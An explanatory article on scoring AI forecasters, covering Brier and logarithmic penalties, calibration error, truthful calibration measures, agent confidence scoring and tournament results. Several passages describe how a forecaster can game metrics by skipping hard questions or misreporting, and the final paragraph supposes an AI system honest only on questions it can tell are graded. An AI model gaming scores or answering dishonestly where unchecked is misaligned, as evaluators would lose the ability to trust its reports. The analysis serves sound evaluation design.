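A system may skip a question or return something that isn't a probability. If these cases don't count, it can lower its average Brier penalty by answering only when it is nearly certain, because an honest report of probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). Giving each missing or invalid report a fixed penalty of 0.25, the same as for a report of 50%, removes this incentive because p(1 − p) is never higher than 0.25.

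In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six language models for the probabilities of 3,000 yes/no events from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the question. On the later half of the events, always forecasting the *base rate*, the share of events that happened, gives a Brier penalty of about 0.216. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.189, but only on the 1,152 questions for which the researchers could extract a probability. Its average would have been 0.203 if each of the other 350 had received a penalty of 0.25, and 0.378, far worse than the base rate, if each had received a penalty of 1.

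The organiser should compare two systems on the same questions and take the difference in penalty on each one. Li and colleagues found average penalties of 0.183 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.192 for Opus 4.6, with 95% intervals of 0.173 to 0.193 and 0.181 to 0.203. The intervals overlap, but the interval for the average difference excludes zero, because the models tended to do badly on the same questions. Li and colleagues calculated these intervals with the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws questions from the test set with replacement and recalculates the result each time. Intervals calculated this way are too narrow if many questions depend on a single event, such as an election.

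### Calibration and discrimination

The most common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Put all questions with the same reported probability q into one group. Let n_q be the number of questions in the group and f_q the share of its events that happened. With n questions in total,

ECE = Σ (n_q/n) |f_q − q|.

If the reports take many different values, evaluators usually sort them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%.

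Suppose 300 of 1,000 lectures fill the hall. Unknown speakers gave 500 of the lectures and filled the hall 50 times, and well-known speakers gave the other 500 and filled it 250 times. A system that always reports 30% has an ECE of 0, although its reports say nothing about which lectures will fill the hall. The Brier penalty does register this, because with f as the overall share, here 0.3, it splits into

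Σ (n_q/n)(q − f_q)² + f(1 − f) − Σ (n_q/n)(f_q − f)².

The sum containing q − f_q measures calibration, and f(1 − f) is the penalty for always reporting the base rate. The sum containing f_q − f measures *discrimination*, which is how well the reports separate events that happen often from events that happen rarely.

| Reports for unknown and well-known speakers | ECE | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier penalty |
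|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 10% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0% and 70% | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.195 |

A system that reports 0% and 70% is badly calibrated but has a lower Brier penalty than one that always reports 30%. Because of cases like this, Agnihotri and Kapoor report the expected calibration error (ECE) of their judges but never use it to rank them.

Foster and Hart give the same split for every proper rule, with that rule's regret in place of the squared gaps. They also cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes. She needs only her own record so far and some randomness in her reports, so good calibration doesn't prove that she knows anything about the events.

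### Calibration measures that do not reward misreporting

ECE can penalise honesty. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025), the true probabilities are spread evenly between ⅓ and ⅔. If all the honest reports differ, each group contains one event, which either happens or doesn't, so the gap between report and outcome is always at least ⅓, and so is the ECE. With 1,000 events, always reporting 50% gives an ECE of about 0.013. Sorting the honest reports into four bins lowers their ECE to about 0.025, which is still about twice as high.

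Random variation within the bins causes the trouble. Let D be the sum of the reports in a bin minus the number of its events that happened. If the reports are honest and correct, the expected value of D² is the sum of p(1 − p) over the bin. The usual squared calibration error divides each bin's D² by the product of n, the total number of reports, and the number of reports in that bin, then adds the results. A bin with few reports therefore adds about as much noise as a bin with many, so a forecaster can lower the total by putting her reports in one bin.

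Hartline and colleagues divide D² by n² instead. The noise then adds up to Σ p(1 − p)/n² no matter how the reports are binned, and bias can only increase the total. Their averaged two-bin calibration error splits the reports into two bins at a boundary between 0 and 1 and averages the result over all boundaries.

Suppose the 1,000 lectures are random draws from a population where half have a 10% chance of filling the hall and half have a 50% chance. The expected error is then 0.00017 for honest reports and 0.00021 for a constant report of 30%, which are their Brier penalties divided by 1,000. Honest reports have the lower expected error, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the number of lectures grows, so the organiser still needs a scoring rule to measure discrimination.

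Reports that give one answer and a confidence in it need a further correction. The noise p(1 − p) is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so giving such an answer with confidence 0 would look perfect. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, add the share of wrong answers divided by n. Each question then contributes 1 − p² instead of p(1 − p), which is lowest for the most probable answer. When they compared versions of an image classifier, the trend in the usual binned error reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000, while their truthful measures gave more stable rankings.

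All this assumes that a system submits its reports before it learns any outcomes. Suppose instead that it forecasts one lecture at a time, and 54 of the first 100 fill the hall after honest reports of 50%. If the next 100 lectures are certain not to fill it, the system can report 50% instead of 0% for eight of them. Exactly half of the 108 lectures with a 50% report have then filled the hall, so the system's calibration looks perfect. The eight false reports worsen its total Brier score by 2 points but lower its ECE.

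Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure can completely remove the incentive to misreport and still separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in the long run. But they greatly reduce the incentive by taking an existing measure, subtracting an allowance for sampling noise, and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. The most a forecaster can gain by misreporting then shrinks almost exponentially with the number of questions.

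### One confident error in 1,000 questions

Under the logarithmic score, a single question can decide which of two systems scores better. Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. System A gives its favoured answer a probability of 80% on all but one question and is right 800 times. System B gives its favoured answer 79% every time and is right 790 times. On the remaining question, which it got wrong, A gave the actual outcome a probability of one in a billion instead of 20%.

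| Average penalty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.520 | 0.514 |
| Logarithmic, reports clipped at one in a million | 0.513 | 0.514 |
| Logarithmic, reports clipped at 0.1% | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Brier | 0.160 | 0.166 |

B wins under the logarithmic score only because of that question, which accounts for 57% of the variance in A's penalties. A bootstrap sample leaves the question out 37% of the time, so the resulting interval mixes samples that give A very different average penalties. A test can also mislead by containing no such error. If A makes one in every 2,000 questions on average, a test of 1,000 questions contains none 61% of the time, and the organiser can't tell from the results that A makes them.

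Clipping the reports at any level above about one in four million makes A the winner, so the organiser has to choose the level in advance.

Unlike clipping, capping the penalty itself can reward false certainty. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) uses a benchmark that caps a scaled version of the CRPS at 5 so that isolated failures don't dominate the average. Suppose the organiser caps the ordinary CRPS at 5 minutes, and a forecaster thinks delays of 0 and 100 minutes are equally likely. Her honest report has a CRPS of 25 either way, so her capped penalty is always 5. If she claims to be certain of 0, her penalty is either 0 or 5, and she expects an average of 2.5.

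The Brier score needs no cap, but it hardly distinguishes a report of one in a billion from one of 1%. The best solution is to publish the Brier and unclipped logarithmic scores together and list the questions with the highest penalties. Here the organiser would learn from the Brier score that A is usually better, and from the logarithmic score that he can't rely on A's smallest probabilities. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) similarly uses a separate measure for each system's highest-loss questions.

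Scoring numeric forecasts with two rules is also useful. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) turned each forecast into a probability of passing a single threshold and applied the Brier score. More capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.50 between capability and performance. On the same forecasts, more capable models did worse under the CRPS, because of errors in the upper tail that a single threshold misses.

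### Agents that report at every step

An AI agent may take many steps to complete a task, such as finding and ordering a product, and report after each step how likely it is to succeed in the end. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, grade the whole series of reports with the *Trajectory Proper Score*. In penalty form it is

Σ w_t S(F_t, Y),

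where F_t is the probability reported at step t, Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, S is a strictly proper penalty for a yes/no event, and the weights w_t are positive. The honest report at each step is the probability of success given everything that has happened so far. It minimises the expected penalty for that step, so honesty at every step minimises the total.

Scoring only the average of the reports can reward dishonesty. An agent that reported 50% at first and now believes 75% can raise the average to 75% by reporting 100%.

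The proof requires weights that the evaluator fixes in advance. By default, Raghu and colleagues give early steps more weight and calculate the weights from the number of steps the task actually took. This can reward dishonest reports when success and failure take different numbers of steps. Suppose a task is equally likely to succeed after four steps or fail after nine. The first report then has a weight of 0.4 if the task succeeds and 0.2 if it fails, so under the Brier score the agent does best to report 67% instead of 50%. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid this problem.

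Many tasks reach a step limit before anyone knows whether they would have succeeded. If the evaluator can estimate the chance of success from that point, for example by letting the agent continue many times, the score can be the average of the penalties for success and failure, weighted by their estimated chances. This keeps the score strictly proper for the steps taken, provided that the stop itself carries no information about the outcome, as with a fixed limit. A monitor that stops tasks when they seem to be failing violates this condition.

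Without such an estimate, Raghu and colleagues count unfinished tasks as failures. The agent then does best by reporting the probability that it will succeed before the limit. Users often want to know this probability, and the evaluator can define the event as success before the limit.

An agent using a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model attempted 500 tasks on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The evaluators excluded 192 tasks that ended because the agent produced malformed output. Of the rest, 163 finished and 145 reached the step limit. The finished tasks took about 10 steps on average and the unfinished ones 30, but the agent's stated confidence was almost the same for both groups. The average logarithmic penalty was 0.816 on the finished tasks alone and 0.657 when the unfinished ones were counted as failures. The penalty fell because the agent's fairly low confidence was penalised only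 lightly on tasks labelled as failures, not because its forecasts had improved.

In customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench, the same model usually stated 90%, 95% or 100% confidence. Recalibrating these numbers with a two-parameter formula lowered the average logarithmic penalty by 5.67 and hardly changed how well they ranked successes above failures. The improvement was this large because the original reports had incurred heavy penalties for near-certainty on tasks that failed. After recalibration, the reports were only 0.008 better than the base rate.

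### Recent results from forecasting tournaments

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, tests AI systems on numeric questions as well as yes/no and multiple-choice ones. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and contestants had to submit a whole probability distribution. Metaculus also asks a team of ten experienced human forecasters, its Pros, to answer some of the questions.

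A contestant's peer score is 100 times the average difference between her logarithmic score and those of the others, so higher is better. The table, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the head-to-head results of a team of leading bots against the Pros. A negative number means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
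| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have therefore almost caught up with the Pros as a team. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the average score gap, based on 99 questions. The bots were ahead by 3.47 on the 21 numeric questions and behind by 2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions, but these samples are small. Metaculus limits yes/no reports to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the largest possible difference on one question is 691 points. A difference that large would change the 99-question average by 7 points, more than the whole gap, but it is unlikely because each team's yes/no forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

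ForecastBench, another benchmark, uses the Brier score. According to the research group Epoch AI, its questions come from prediction markets and databases, and all concern outcomes that nobody knows yet. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty because the newest models and its human superforecasters answered entirely different questions, as it explains in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the models had probably caught up with the superforecasters.

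Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is sound, since no adjustment can fully replace a comparison on the same questions.

For the market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested by August 2026 did worse than that price, and none did better after a correction for the number of tests. A system could therefore get an excellent score on those questions by copying the price.

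### Why a good score does not prove honesty

A system that copies a market price may be accurate without reporting a belief of its own. Recalibrated reports may be too, since a formula outside the model converts its stated confidence into the published number. A single model can also give several different probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor read probabilities from the same 27-billion-parameter base model in two ways. Its usual next-token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.141, and those from a specially trained output layer had an error of 0.074. The lower error makes the trained layer more useful, but it doesn't show which probability, if either, the model relies on internally.

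A proper score also gives no guarantee about a reporter who doesn't maximise her expected score. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, study reporters who value a payment z at −e^(−θz), where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. Suppose the payment is $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty, and z is in hundreds of dollars. A forecaster with θ = 1 values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $38. If she believes p, her best report r satisfies

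ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(r/(1 − r)) + θ(2r − 1).

For p = 0.75 this gives r = 0.68, and her best report approaches 0.5 as θ grows.

If the organiser knows θ, he can adjust the payments s so that e^(−θs) is a proper penalty. If he doesn't, he can learn very little by paying the forecaster in money. Liu and Saona show that, except when she reports certainty, a rule that is proper for every θ must either ignore her report or pay one amount if the outcome she called more likely happens and a smaller amount otherwise. He can then learn which outcome she thinks is more likely, but not how likely she thinks it is. Paying her in lottery tickets avoids this problem.

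Scoring rules can also be chosen to give a forecaster the strongest incentive to put effort into research before she reports. For a yes/no event, one of the best rules for this makes payments that depend only on the outcome and on whether her report is above or below her initial probability. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, so an organiser who wants both research and exact probabilities has to compromise.

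Contests can encourage forecasters to report riskier probabilities than they believe. Metaculus divides tournament prizes among contestants with positive total peer scores, in proportion to the square of each total. The expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance, so a contestant can gain by reporting probabilities that increase the variance. With many independent questions, the squared expected value grows much faster than the variance, so the incentive fades. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for large tournaments.

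A test is evidence only about the kind of questions it contains. The organiser can widen its reach by collecting reports on a large pool of questions and then grading a random sample. If he finds no serious failure in a sample of 1,000, the failure rate across the pool could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how far this success carries over to others, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Many of these other questions have no answer that anyone can check. A system that could tell which questions the organiser was able to grade might report honestly on those and dishonestly on the rest, and it would score the same as a system that was always honest.
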